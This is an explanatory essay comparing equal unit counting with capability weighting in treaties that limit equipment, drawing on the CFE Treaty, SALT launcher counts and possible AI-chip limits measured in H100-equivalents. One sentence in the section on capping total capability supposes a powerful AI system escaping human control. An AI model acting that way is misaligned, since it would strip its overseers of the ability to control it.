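# Counting every unit equally or weighting by capability in treaties that limit equipment, from tanks and missiles to AI chips

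## What a treaty counts when it limits equipment

Many arms control treaties limit how many machines, such as tanks, aircraft or missiles, each party may hold. Negotiators must first decide what counts as one unit, which is difficult because the machines are seldom all alike. Suppose two states each hold 1,000 items of some kind, and each of the first state's items is four times as strong as each of the second's. A treaty that caps both states at 1,000 items leaves the first with four times the total strength of the second, even though their limits are equal. A treaty that caps total strength instead has to specify how strong each item is, and both governments have to accept those values.

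The same problem would arise in a treaty on the computer chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Drafts of such a treaty exist, but no government has signed one.

Treaty-limited equipment means the kinds of item whose number or total capability a treaty caps. The unit of account is what the parties add up to check whether each is within its limit, such as tanks, tons or computing power. How much a single large missile counts depends on the unit. If the unit is the launcher, meaning the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires it, the missile counts as one. If the unit is the warhead, the missile may count as ten if it carries a MIRV (a payload of several warheads that can each go to a different target). If the unit is throw-weight, the mass a missile can deliver toward its targets (warheads plus the equipment that releases them), the missile may count for more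 than several smaller ones combined. The US-Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s counted launchers.

A ceiling caps the total, and a sublimit caps one class of items within it. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) had both, and it counted every battle tank as one. Each of two groups of states could hold 20,000 tanks, with no more than 16,500 of them in active units.

### The two rules as formulas

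Write nᵢ for the number of items of type i that a state holds. Equal counting adds the numbers:

N = Σ nᵢ

Capability weighting first multiplies each number by a weight, wᵢ, which is an agreed measure of what one item of that type can do:

W = Σ wᵢnᵢ

The ceiling then applies to N or to W. Equal counting is a special case of weighting in which every weight is 1. Negotiators who decline to discuss weights therefore still assign them, giving a forty-year-old item the same weight as a new one. They also give a weight of zero to anything outside the treaty's definitions, since a state may hold as many of those items as it likes.

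Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight and the ceiling changes nothing. When parties disagree over weights, they are therefore disagreeing over how many units of one type should count as much as one unit of another. Under equal counting, the rate is always one for one.

An invented example shows the effect of each rule. States A and B each hold 1,000 items. Modern items have a weight of 4 and old ones a weight of 1. State A's items are mostly modern and State B's are mostly old.

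| Situation | State A | State B | W of A | W of B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any treaty | 200 old, 800 modern | 900 old, 100 modern | 3,400 | 1,300 | 4,700 |
| Ceiling of N = 800, after the cuts | 800 modern | 700 old, 100 modern | 3,200 | 1,100 | 4,300 |
| Ceiling of N = 800, after B modernizes | 800 modern | 800 modern | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Ceiling of W = 2,000, after the cuts | 500 modern | 900 old, 100 modern | 2,000 | 1,300 | 3,300 |

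Under the ceiling of 800 items, each state scraps its 200 oldest. A loses 6% of its capability and B loses 15%, so A's capability goes from 2.6 times B's to 2.9 times. B then replaces its 700 remaining old items with modern ones, which the treaty allows. The two states now have equal capability, and their combined capability is 36% higher than before they signed.

Under the ceiling on W, by contrast, A has to give up 41% of its capability, while B gives up nothing and may add 175 modern items. The combined total cannot pass 4,000, which is below where it started, but it is not obvious why A would sign.

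This assumes that the weight of 4 is right. Suppose a modern item is worth only two old ones. A's 500 modern items are then worth 1,000 old ones, and B could fill its whole allowance with 2,000 old items and end up twice as strong as A. Weighting and equal counting are both off by a factor of two here, since equal counting treats a true ratio of two as one. In general, if the true ratio is r and the treaty's weight w is too high, weighting is off by a factor of w/r and equal counting by a factor of r. Weighting is therefore more accurate whenever r is greater than the square root of w. Even a badly exaggerated weight can be more accurate than equal counting when the types differ a lot, but when they differ only a little, the error in the weight can easily be larger than the difference it was meant to capture.

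### What the limit is for

The choice between counting every unit equally and weighting units by capability also depends on what the parties want from a limit. They usually want some mixture of parity between rivals, a cap on total capability, and predictability.

Parity means that neither rival can outmatch the other. If the two sides hold about the same mix of old and modern items, N measures parity well, and weights would add little while giving the sides more to argue about. If the mixes differ, as they do for A and B, equal numbers can hide a large imbalance that only some form of weighting will reveal. Parity does not depend on the level of forces, so two states can be equal at 500 items or at 50,000.

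A cap on total capability suits people who think the danger depends on the total, whoever holds it. Someone who fears that a very powerful AI system could escape human control worries about how much computing power is available to build one. Equal American and Chinese stocks would do little to reassure them if both were huge. Equal counting serves this aim worst, because a ceiling of N items limits capability only to N times the weight of the best item anyone can make, and that weight rises with every new generation. A weighted ceiling stays where the parties set it as long as they keep the weights up to date.

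Predictability is a more modest goal. A government wants to know roughly what its rival will have in five years and to find out early if the forecast is wrong, and even a generous ceiling helps with that. Equal counting has the advantage because inspectors can count objects without first agreeing on how well they perform. The advantage shrinks when the objects improve quickly, since a reliable forecast of 800 items is of little use if nobody knows what each item will be able to do by then.

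States can also seek predictability without limiting anything. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Washington and Moscow adopted several such measures during the Cold War, and these are the nearest precedent for what the United States and China have so far agreed on AI.

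### AI accelerators and how to measure them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic behind AI models. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. Running the model means using those numbers to compute an answer to a question. Both consist of enormous amounts of multiplication and addition, which companies divide among thousands of chips.

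The most common measure of a chip is its peak arithmetic speed, the largest number of operations it can do in a second, which makers quote in trillions. Chips run slower than this peak in real work.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses to store each number. Sixteen bits give more precision than eight, but a chip can usually process eight-bit numbers about twice as fast. A treaty that weighted chips by peak speed would therefore have to specify the number format.

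Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. If it is low, the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. (A multiplication and the addition that goes with it count as two operations.) Nvidia's H100 chip does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, 1,980 × 8 = 15,840. Multiplying by bit length keeps a maker from doubling a chip's score just by quoting its speed in a smaller format.

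An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, used as a common unit for different chips. A chip's TPP divided by 15,840 gives its value in H100-equivalents, which is its weight in the formula for W. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 3,960 has a weight of 0.25, so 1,000 of them count as 250 H100-equivalents, while 1,000 H100s count as 1,000. Under equal counting, both stocks are 1,000 chips.

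TPP does not include memory bandwidth. Two chips with the same TPP get the same weight even if one moves data at half the rate of the other, though the slower chip might take nearly twice as long on tasks limited by memory bandwidth. Choosing TPP as the weight is therefore a judgment about which kind of capability matters, much like setting every weight to 1.

### Where the United States and China stand

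As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed no limit on computing hardware. Their agreements mostly concern communication. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue to follow in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Lonergan points out that these plans include no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power between the two countries, and she concludes that they are not arms control.

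The US-China dialogue planned for November was to cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), while the two countries went on competing.

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Even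 in Bessent's version, the understanding concerns how a state uses AI, so a government could honor it with any number of chips.

Chips are a separate and much less friendly matter. The United States restricts what China may buy, without China's agreement, and the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, the new rule closes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in data centers abroad, and it adds license requirements for five countries where the risk of diversion is high. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George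 Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or semiconductor export controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting.

A hardware treaty would also have to start from very unequal holdings. Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that if Washington takes a more transactional line with Beijing, the American lead would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to between three and five times by 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. If Washington enforces its controls strictly, the lead would reach twelve times in 2027 and be between five and seventeen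 times by 2030, again depending on Chinese production. These scenarios vary widely, but the two sides are not close to level in any of them.

Nuclear negotiators face a similar gap. New START, the last nuclear arms pact between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a replacement that includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, so China has less reason to accept limits, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). With a sevenfold gap in computing power, an equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States to give up six-sevenths of its capacity, while one at the American level would require no cuts and let China grow sevenfold.

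## The case for counting every unit equally, and the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty was the largest trial of equal counting. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, the 22 states that signed the treaty in November 1990 declared 201,005 pieces of equipment covered by its limits, of more than 240 types. Each piece counted as one within its category, whether its design dated from the Second World War or was almost new.

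The argument for counting every unit equally rests on what rival governments can agree on and then check. It doesn't assume that all tanks are equally good.

Counting every unit equally makes a treaty easier to verify, because an inspector can count the tanks in a depot without assessing each one. To weight tanks by capability, the inspector would also need to know how well each tank's armor stops a modern shell, how far its gunner can see at night and how often its engine breaks down. Little of this is visible from outside, and armies keep much of it secret.

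A number is also hard to dispute for long. If a government declares 400 tanks at a base and inspectors find 430, a second visit can settle the disagreement. Inspectors can't settle whether a tank is worth 1.3 or 1.5 of another, because the answer depends on the terrain, the crew and the kind of war expected. The CFE Treaty soon produced a dispute over numbers. A Congressional Budget Office (CBO) memorandum, printed with *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*, the closing remarks of the chief American negotiator, reported that some NATO officials suspected the Soviet Union of leaving up to 40,000 weapons out of its declaration, equal to about a fifth of the total that all 22 states had declared. American intelligence had apparently lost track of equipment that the Soviet army moved east of the Ural Mountains, outside the treaty's area, before the signing. Three months later, the gap between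 American estimates and the Soviet figures had narrowed to fewer than 2,000 to 3,000 weapons.

Equal numbers also give negotiators an obvious place to settle. If one side proposes to keep 20,000 tanks and leave its rival 18,000, the rival will ask for 18,500, and no unequal figure is much easier to defend than the next. The bargaining over the CFE Treaty fits this fairly well. A congressional committee's report, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes as *Inspections and Verification*, describes the negotiations. NATO wanted 16,500 artillery pieces for each side, while the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, wanted 24,000 and later 20,000, which became the limit. The ceiling for attack helicopters rose from 1,900 to 2,000 at Soviet request. In every category, the two sides still ended with the same limit. Combat aircraft were the hardest case, since the eastern states had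 over 2,000 more than NATO and the Soviet Union wanted to keep that lead. Even then, Soviet negotiators argued that if NATO wanted equality, it could build up to the eastern total.

The last argument for equal counting is that no party has to reveal the quality of its equipment or argue about it. Under a weighted treaty, 22 governments would have had to agree on a weight for each of more than 240 types. Each government would have wanted low weights for its own equipment, so that it could keep more, and high weights for its rivals'. The best evidence for either claim would have been secret test results. Under the CFE Treaty, the only technical data the parties exchanged on a tank were its type, national name, main gun caliber and physical weight. For a combat aircraft, they exchanged only names. Both lists are in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol on Existing Types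 of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, the part of the treaty that names the equipment it covers. The parties also had to supply black-and-white photographs of each type that included a measuring gauge.

### Why negotiators gave up on counting soldiers

The case for counting every unit equally depends on the listed items being easy to recognize and staying that way. Troops don't meet that condition, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact had spent 16 years trying to limit them before the CFE talks began.

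In January 1973, 12 NATO states and all 7 members of the Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Central Europe. The talks dealt mainly with troop numbers. NATO said the Pact had many more troops in the region, and the Pact denied it. Since neither side would accept the other's figures, they could not agree on how many soldiers each would have to withdraw to reach a common level.

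In December 1985 the Western governments proposed setting this "data dispute" aside. The United States and the Soviet Union would make small cuts first, and intensive monitoring would then help establish figures that both sides accepted. The Pact replied that the inspections were too intrusive for such small cuts. The talks ended on February 2, 1989, without an agreement.

Soldiers are hard to count for reasons that have little to do with their quality. Negotiators would have had to decide whether to include reservists, naval infantry and troops in transit between postings. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American negotiators in the later CFE talks expected that counting equipment would be challenging but that counting personnel could become impossible, especially while armies were reorganizing, shrinking or expanding quickly. Cuts in troops are also easier to reverse,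 because a government can recall soldiers it has sent home but cannot restore a tank it has destroyed.

The MBFR talks are therefore evidence about the choice of what to count, and provide little evidence against weighting by capability. A limit on troops counts a conscript and a veteran equally, yet the two sides still could not agree on the totals. Equal counting removes the argument over quality, but it doesn't help if the parties disagree about which units exist.

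When NATO prepared for new talks in the late 1980s, its members agreed to seek limits on equipment instead of manpower, especially the equipment that a Warsaw Pact offensive would need. They had a military reason as well as a practical one, since even a large army can hardly overrun a country without tanks, artillery and armored carriers.

The Warsaw Pact also wanted troop ceilings, and in February 1990 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal to limit American and Soviet forces stationed in Central Europe to 195,000 each. The two governments dropped the subject that September because the Soviet Union was by then planning to withdraw all its forces from the region. The signatories instead declared that they would not increase their peacetime troop strength while further talks continued. Germany, which had just reunified, separately promised to limit its armed forces to 370,000.

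### How the treaty defined and counted a tank

The treaty set ceilings for five categories of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. The ceilings applied to two groups of states, the 16 members of NATO and the 6 remaining members of the Warsaw Pact. One of the categories, armored combat vehicles, consists mostly of infantry carriers, along with some lighter vehicles that have a heavy gun. The holdings below are the revised declarations of February 1991, which *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) lists by country.

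| Category | Ceiling for each group | NATO held | Eastern group held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 24,366 | 31,713 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,228 | 41,832 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,744 | 24,754 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,708 | 8,368 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,594 | 1,662 |

Under these ceilings lay further limits by region, by country and by readiness, which a later section covers.

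The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) defines a battle tank by features that an inspector can measure. A tank is a tracked armored fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 metric tons without crew, fuel, ammunition or removable armor, and has a gun of at least 75 millimeters that can turn through a full circle. New wheeled vehicles that meet the other criteria also count as tanks.

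The Soviet T-34 and the American M-1 both pass this test, though they are very different tanks. The T-34 fought in the Second World War, weighs around 30 tons, and has a 76 or 85 millimeter gun in a rotating turret. The M-1 entered service in the 1980s, weighs more than 50 tons, and has a 105 or 120 millimeter gun. It can hit targets on the move and at night at ranges that a T-34 crew could not have attempted. The treaty's list of existing battle tanks includes both, along with the M-47, an American design from the early 1950s, and the T-80, then the newest Soviet type on the list. The list covers all models and versions of each type, so an army could also rebuild a tank with better sights and armor without changing its count.

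Artillery spanned an even wider range. A Škoda howitzer listed as "Model 1914/1934" counted the same as the Smerch, a Soviet launcher that fires a salvo of large rockets.

Under Article III, every item that meets a definition and is inside the treaty's area counts, with seven exceptions. A state may leave out equipment that is still being manufactured, used only for research, part of a historical collection, decommissioned and awaiting disposal, or awaiting export. It may also leave out certain vehicles and helicopters that belong to internal security forces, and anything that crosses the area in transit within seven days. A tank that is obsolete or in poor condition still counts until its owner formally retires it.

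The exceptions had to match a state's normal practice. *Article III* (Federation of American Scientists), the American government's commentary on the article, gives the example of a state that has used about 50 tanks for research for years and suddenly declares 500 for that purpose. The other parties could treat that as a breach.

The two sides still had to argue over the boundary of each definition. NATO first proposed that a tank should weigh at least 26 tons and later lowered the figure to 20, while the Pact wanted to include anything over 16. Some light tanks weighed between the two sides' figures and would have escaped the tank limit under NATO's original proposal. The sides settled on 16.5 tons in June 1990. The Soviet PT-76, an amphibious light tank of about 14 tons, was just under that threshold and counted as an armored combat vehicle.

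Capability could also affect which equipment the treaty counted. According to the government analysis attached to the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which sent the treaty to the US Senate, negotiators left one Soviet 100-millimeter antitank gun off the artillery list. The gun could fire indirectly, as artillery does, but not accurately. The analysis also says that the definition of a tank opens with a general description of heavy firepower, mobility and protection, ahead of the measurements, so that the parties could agree to count a future vehicle with a smaller but more capable gun as a tank.

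The same dispute was harder to settle for aircraft. NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could deliver munitions. The eastern states wanted to count by mission and leave out interceptors and combat trainers, arguing that these did not support an offensive on land. Moscow had also reassigned 500 aircraft to naval units and argued that the treaty did not apply to them. NATO's negotiators answered that naval insignia on a fighter were little evidence that it would stay out of a land war. The parties put the naval aircraft in a side declaration, with a limit of 430 for each group of states.

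After the signing, the Soviet Union made a similar claim about ground equipment, saying that tanks, armored vehicles and artillery in its naval infantry, coastal defense and some other forces did not count. The claim covered about 3,500 items, by the CBO's figures, and none of the other 21 signatories accepted it. The dispute delayed ratification for several months, until the Soviet Union pledged in June 1991 to stay within the ceilings with those items included.

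These quarrels qualify the claim that numbers are hard to dispute. Both sides could see the 3,500 vehicles, but they disagreed about whether the treaty covered the units that owned them. Still, each quarrel had only a few possible answers, and the parties agreed on one every time. It is hard to imagine them agreeing on 240 weights, although the negotiators in Vienna never had to try.

### The cuts, and where the better tanks went

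To get under the ceilings, the eastern group had to give up 37% of its tanks, 28% of its armored combat vehicles and 19% each of its artillery and combat aircraft. The Soviet Union alone had to remove 7,575 tanks, more than the 5,904 that the United States kept in Europe. NATO planned to cut 21% of its tanks and none of its aircraft. Much of NATO's reduction came from East German stocks, which had passed to it when Germany reunified six weeks before the signing. Excluding those stocks, NATO had to destroy about 3,700 weapons, or 6% of its total, according to the CBO.

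The national reductions that Koulik and Kokoski list add up to about 45,800 items, roughly 29,900 of them in the east. (Their printed total of 51,753 is too high, mainly because it includes Czechoslovakia's entire stock of 6,305 items instead of only its cut.) These figures show what countries were obliged to cut as of early 1991, not what they had destroyed. The parties did reach the ceilings. In the 1999 agreement to adapt the treaty, published by the OSCE, the European security organization, they noted that they had met the original objective of no more than 40,000 tanks, 60,000 armored combat vehicles and 40,000 artillery pieces in the whole area.

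Destruction followed the same one-for-one rule. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing* reductions, published by the Federation of American Scientists, required a state to bring each tank to a declared site with its hull, turret and main gun. Workers could then cut it up, blow it up, crush it or bend it out of shape, and other parties could send inspectors to watch. States could also convert a limited number of tanks into vehicles such as bulldozers and fire-fighting vehicles.

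Scrapping a T-34 counted the same as scrapping an M-1, so any army with both old and new tanks would destroy its oldest first. NATO did the same across the alliance. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands had more tanks than their new national limits allowed, and many of these were better than the tanks in use in Turkey, Greece and Spain. In December 1990, NATO's defense ministers endorsed a plan to pass surplus modern equipment to such allies, which would then scrap older equipment of their own. This practice became known as cascading.

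An American government table of November 1991, printed with Woolsey, lists planned transfers to allies of 2,600 tanks, 1,044 armored combat vehicles and 200 artillery pieces. The last column below, calculated from the others, shows how many existing tanks each country would have had to remove to take the new ones and stay within its limit.

| Recipient | Tanks held, November 1990 | National limit | Tanks to receive | Own tanks to remove |
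|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 2,823 | 2,795 | 1,052 | 1,080 |
| Greece | 1,879 | 1,735 | 804 | 948 |
| Spain | 854 | 794 | 532 | 592 |
| Denmark | 419 | 353 | 110 | 176 |
| Portugal | 146 | 300 | 80 | 0 |
| Italy | 1,246 | 1,348 | 22 | 0 |

The transfers raised the combined number of tanks that Turkey, Greece, Spain and Denmark had to remove from 298 to 2,796. The United States had to reduce its holdings in Europe by 1,898 tanks and planned to give away 1,993, so on these figures it did not need to scrap any. Newly transferred tanks would make up two-thirds of Spain's permitted tank force and more than a third of Turkey's.

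Most of these tanks were American M60s and German Leopard 1s, which were far from NATO's best and modern only compared with the tanks they replaced.

### Did cascading defeat the treaty's purpose?

If the treaty was meant to reduce the total capability of the armies in Europe, cascading partly defeated that purpose. NATO ended with the same number of tanks with or without cascading, but cascading left it with better ones. The four countries that had to make room were to receive 2,498 tanks. If an M60 was worth two of the older tanks, scrapping that many old tanks instead of M60s would have left NATO with extra capability equal to 2,498 old tanks. In the terms of the earlier formulas, N fell as the treaty required, but W fell by much less than one would expect from N alone.

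This practice did not violate the treaty. Koulik and Kokoski write that the treaty anticipates it as a way to keep modern weapons by giving up older ones instead. The treaty also let all parties modernize within their limits. NATO could reduce its simple infantry carriers and more than double its better-armed infantry fighting vehicles, from close to 8,000 to a limit of 18,000. Any army could replace single-shot howitzers with rocket launchers.

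The signatories stated a different purpose in the treaty's preamble, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. They committed themselves to a stable balance at lower levels, to removing disparities that threaten stability and, "as a matter of high priority", to eliminating the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. The White House's analysis treats these objectives as the measure of the treaty's success. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022) gives much the same aim for the limits.

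By that standard, cascading did little harm and probably some good. It moved equipment mainly from central Europe, where most of it stood, to the alliance's northern and southern edges. This reduced the forces in the center, where a surprise attack by either side would most likely have come. The transfers may also have made the treaty easier to accept. The United States could comply by giving tanks to its allies, and those allies got better vehicles in return for scrapping old ones at their own expense. However, the most equipment went to Greece and Turkey, which were rivals as well as allies. The CFE limits dealt with the balance between two groups of states and did nothing to preserve the balance between those two countries.

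Before the signing, the Soviet army spared large quantities of equipment by moving it east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. Those weapons kept their full capability, but the CBO estimated that they were more than 1,500 miles from NATO's eastern border. That distance mattered because the treaty was meant to prevent a surprise attack.

### The objection that equal numbers hid unequal forces

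Critics of equal counting can accept all of this and still say that the treaty's central promise of a balance between the two sides was partly an illusion. The CBO wrote at the time that the two alliances would have equal numbers of weapons but that NATO's "historical edge in the quality of its weapons" should give it an advantage. The CBO tried to measure that advantage with the US Army's capability scores. If the scores were even roughly right, the treaty's equal ceilings left the two sides with unequal forces.

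The usual reply is that the treaty had to remove the means of surprise attack, and that this did not require an exact balance. For decades Western governments had feared that the Warsaw Pact's superiority in numbers would let it attack with little warning, and they relied on nuclear weapons to offset that superiority. A surprise attack requires a large advantage already in place, because building one would take months and reveal the plan. Cutting eastern tanks from 31,713 to 20,000 removed much of that advantage, whether or not each remaining tank was as good as a NATO one.

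The reply is sound for this case, but it depends on a fact that its defenders tend not to mention. The Warsaw Pact had more tanks, but they were generally worse than NATO's. NATO's advantage in quality therefore reduced the danger that the treaty was meant to remove, and counting every tank equally was safe for NATO because it understated NATO's relative strength. If the Warsaw Pact had been ahead in both numbers and quality, equal ceilings would have left it with the stronger army and perhaps still able to attack.

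For the same reason, the reply was less reassuring in Moscow, but quality was not the main Soviet complaint. The ceilings applied to groups of states, and the eastern group fell apart during the negotiations. Dmitriy Yazov, the Soviet defense minister, said in November 1990 that people now compared NATO with the Soviet Union alone, which left Moscow behind by 1 to 1.5 in tanks and armored vehicles. The planned holdings of 19,142 tanks for NATO and 13,150 for the Soviet Union roughly match that ratio. Weighting tanks by capability would not have prevented this imbalance, because it came from a change in who counted as a side and not from a change in the tanks' quality.

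The counting rule does not by itself explain why the Soviet Union accepted such terms. *Inspections and Verification* offers a large part of the answer. In December 1988, before the CFE negotiations began, Mikhail Gorbachev had promised to cut 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from the Soviet forces in Europe without asking for anything in return. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* concludes that equal ceilings mostly reduced Soviet forces and barely touched NATO's, and that this would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. Equal counting gave the two sides a simple form for the agreement, but that form had also been available during the 16 years of MBFR, so the willingness to make very unequal cuts came from elsewhere.

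The count also worked only if both sides kept supplying figures. Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty on December 12, 2007, and ten years later its data were still missing from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017).

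## Launcher counting in SALT and the dispute over missile size

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969, and the two governments chose to count launchers. A launcher's capability depends on the missile inside it, and launchers improved about tenfold within a few years. An army can rarely improve a tank that much.

The talks produced two main agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defenses. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

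### What satellites could count

Earlier disarmament plans had failed because they needed foreign inspectors on the ground, according to Firmage and Henry's 1975 law article *Vladivostok and Beyond*. SALT relied instead on what each side could observe from outside, mainly with satellites, radar and radio receivers. Silos suited this method because they are large and do not move. Even Edward Luttwak, a strategist who opposed the later SALT II treaty, accepted that American intelligence could count uncamouflaged silos, though he said everything beyond that was uncertain. He is quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), a collection of quotations for and against the treaty.

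In *The START Proposal*, a Congressional Research Service paper, Lowenthal (1982) explains why other units were harder to check than launchers. Once a missile is in its silo, only a physical inspection can show how many warheads it carries. Satellites can see raw materials arriving at a missile factory but not what the factory makes. Analysts could estimate throw-weight only by intercepting the radio signals that a missile sends back during test flights, and the Soviet Union encrypted some of these. SALT I limited launchers partly for these reasons. A launcher is also easy to destroy in plain view. The procedure for a silo was to cut its cables and power, blow it up and fill the hole with dirt.

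Counting launchers was a reasonable way to count missiles as long as each launcher could fire only once in a war. The Interim Agreement did not limit missiles in storage, however, and some Soviet missiles left their silos before their engines ignited. Some American analysts worried that this might allow crews to reload the silos. SALT II later banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites.

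### The numbers allowed to each side

The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 38% more launchers than the United States. The figures below come from Firmage and Henry, except the totals, which are sums of those figures.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles, existing or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
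| Most submarine launchers allowed, if older launchers are retired | 710 | 950 |

The United States could go above 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union above 740, only by retiring an older launcher for each new one, so the totals would hardly change.

The numbers were unequal mainly because the agreement froze what each side already had. When the talks began, the Soviet Union had some 1,040 ICBM launchers, about as many as the United States, according to Senate testimony by a former adviser to the American delegation (Van Cleave, 1972, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*). The Soviet Union kept building silos during the negotiations, while the United States did not.

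American officials could accept this because the count left out most of their country's advantages. The United States had more bombers, more accurate missiles and about twice as many deliverable warheads, and its submarines spent more of their time within range of their targets. Firmage and Henry put the share of submarine missiles in firing position at 60% for the United States and 40% for the Soviet Union. At those rates, 710 American launchers would keep about 426 missiles in position and 950 Soviet launchers about 380.

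*SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, says the higher Soviet ceiling kept the two arsenals roughly equivalent. The unequal ceilings were therefore a crude kind of capability weighting. The negotiators applied it once, to the totals, and the agreement had no way to adjust it as Soviet missiles improved.

### How extra warheads escaped the limit

A government that has reached its ceiling may not build another silo, but it may replace a single-warhead missile in an existing silo with one that carries several warheads (a MIRV). The launcher still counts as one, so the additional warheads use up none of the allowance.

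The United States had 1,000 silos for Minuteman, its main ICBM. It put the three-warhead Minuteman III in 550 of them and left one-warhead missiles in the other 450. The force went from 1,000 warheads to 2,100, but its count under the agreement stayed at 1,000. The change was greater at sea. A submarine with 16 tubes counted as 16 launchers, but its Poseidon missiles could carry about ten warheads each and strike up to 160 targets in total.

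Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and had room for more warheads. The biggest, the SS-18, could carry ten, and it went into the 308 Soviet silos that had held an older heavy missile, the SS-9. Fully loaded, the missiles in those silos would carry 3,080 warheads, enough to aim three at each Minuteman silo without using any of the roughly 1,100 other Soviet ICBMs.

Land-based missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) worried even people who cared little about total numbers, because they could reward striking first. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys, and gains nothing by striking first. If each missile has ten, one missile might destroy several in their silos, so both sides have a reason to fire before they lose theirs.

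Warhead totals rose quickly in the 1970s, while the number of American missile launchers barely changed. The United States had roughly 4,000 strategic warheads in 1970, according to an article by Senator Charles Mathias reprinted in 1979 in the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves*. According to the same issue, the American total rose from 6,000 to 8,500 between 1972 and 1974, while the two governments negotiated the next agreement, and had reached about 10,000 by 1979. The issue gives the Soviet Union 2,500 warheads in 1972 and forecasts perhaps 11,000 by 1985, including cruise missiles.

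### The argument from throw-weight

Critics of the Interim Agreement said that the Soviet advantage in missile size would outlast the American advantages. They expected Soviet engineers to learn to build MIRVs and better guidance within a few years. Soviet missiles would then still be several times larger than American ones, and could carry more or heavier warheads.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favored large defense budgets, made this case at hearings in July 1972 where Van Cleave testified. Jackson pointed out that the Soviet Union could put a new missile in each of its heavy silos without breaking the agreement. Van Cleave replied that Soviet forces would look much the same in five years with or without the agreement. Both men also feared the political effect of the United States formally accepting smaller numbers than the Soviet Union.

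The agreement did try to limit missile size by forbidding the conversion of launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States declared on its own that it would treat any missile above 70 cubic meters as heavy, just over the 69 of the SS-11, the most common Soviet type. By 1975 the Soviet Union was replacing SS-11s with the SS-19, which was about 50 percent larger and had a throw-weight of about 7,500 pounds instead of 2,500, but each launcher still counted as one.

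A second rule barred increases of more than 10 to 15% in a silo's dimensions, but left unclear whether this meant depth, diameter or both. Increasing both by 15% would add 52% to a silo's volume. SALT II later capped the increase in volume at 32%, the amount gained by increasing only the diameter by 15%.

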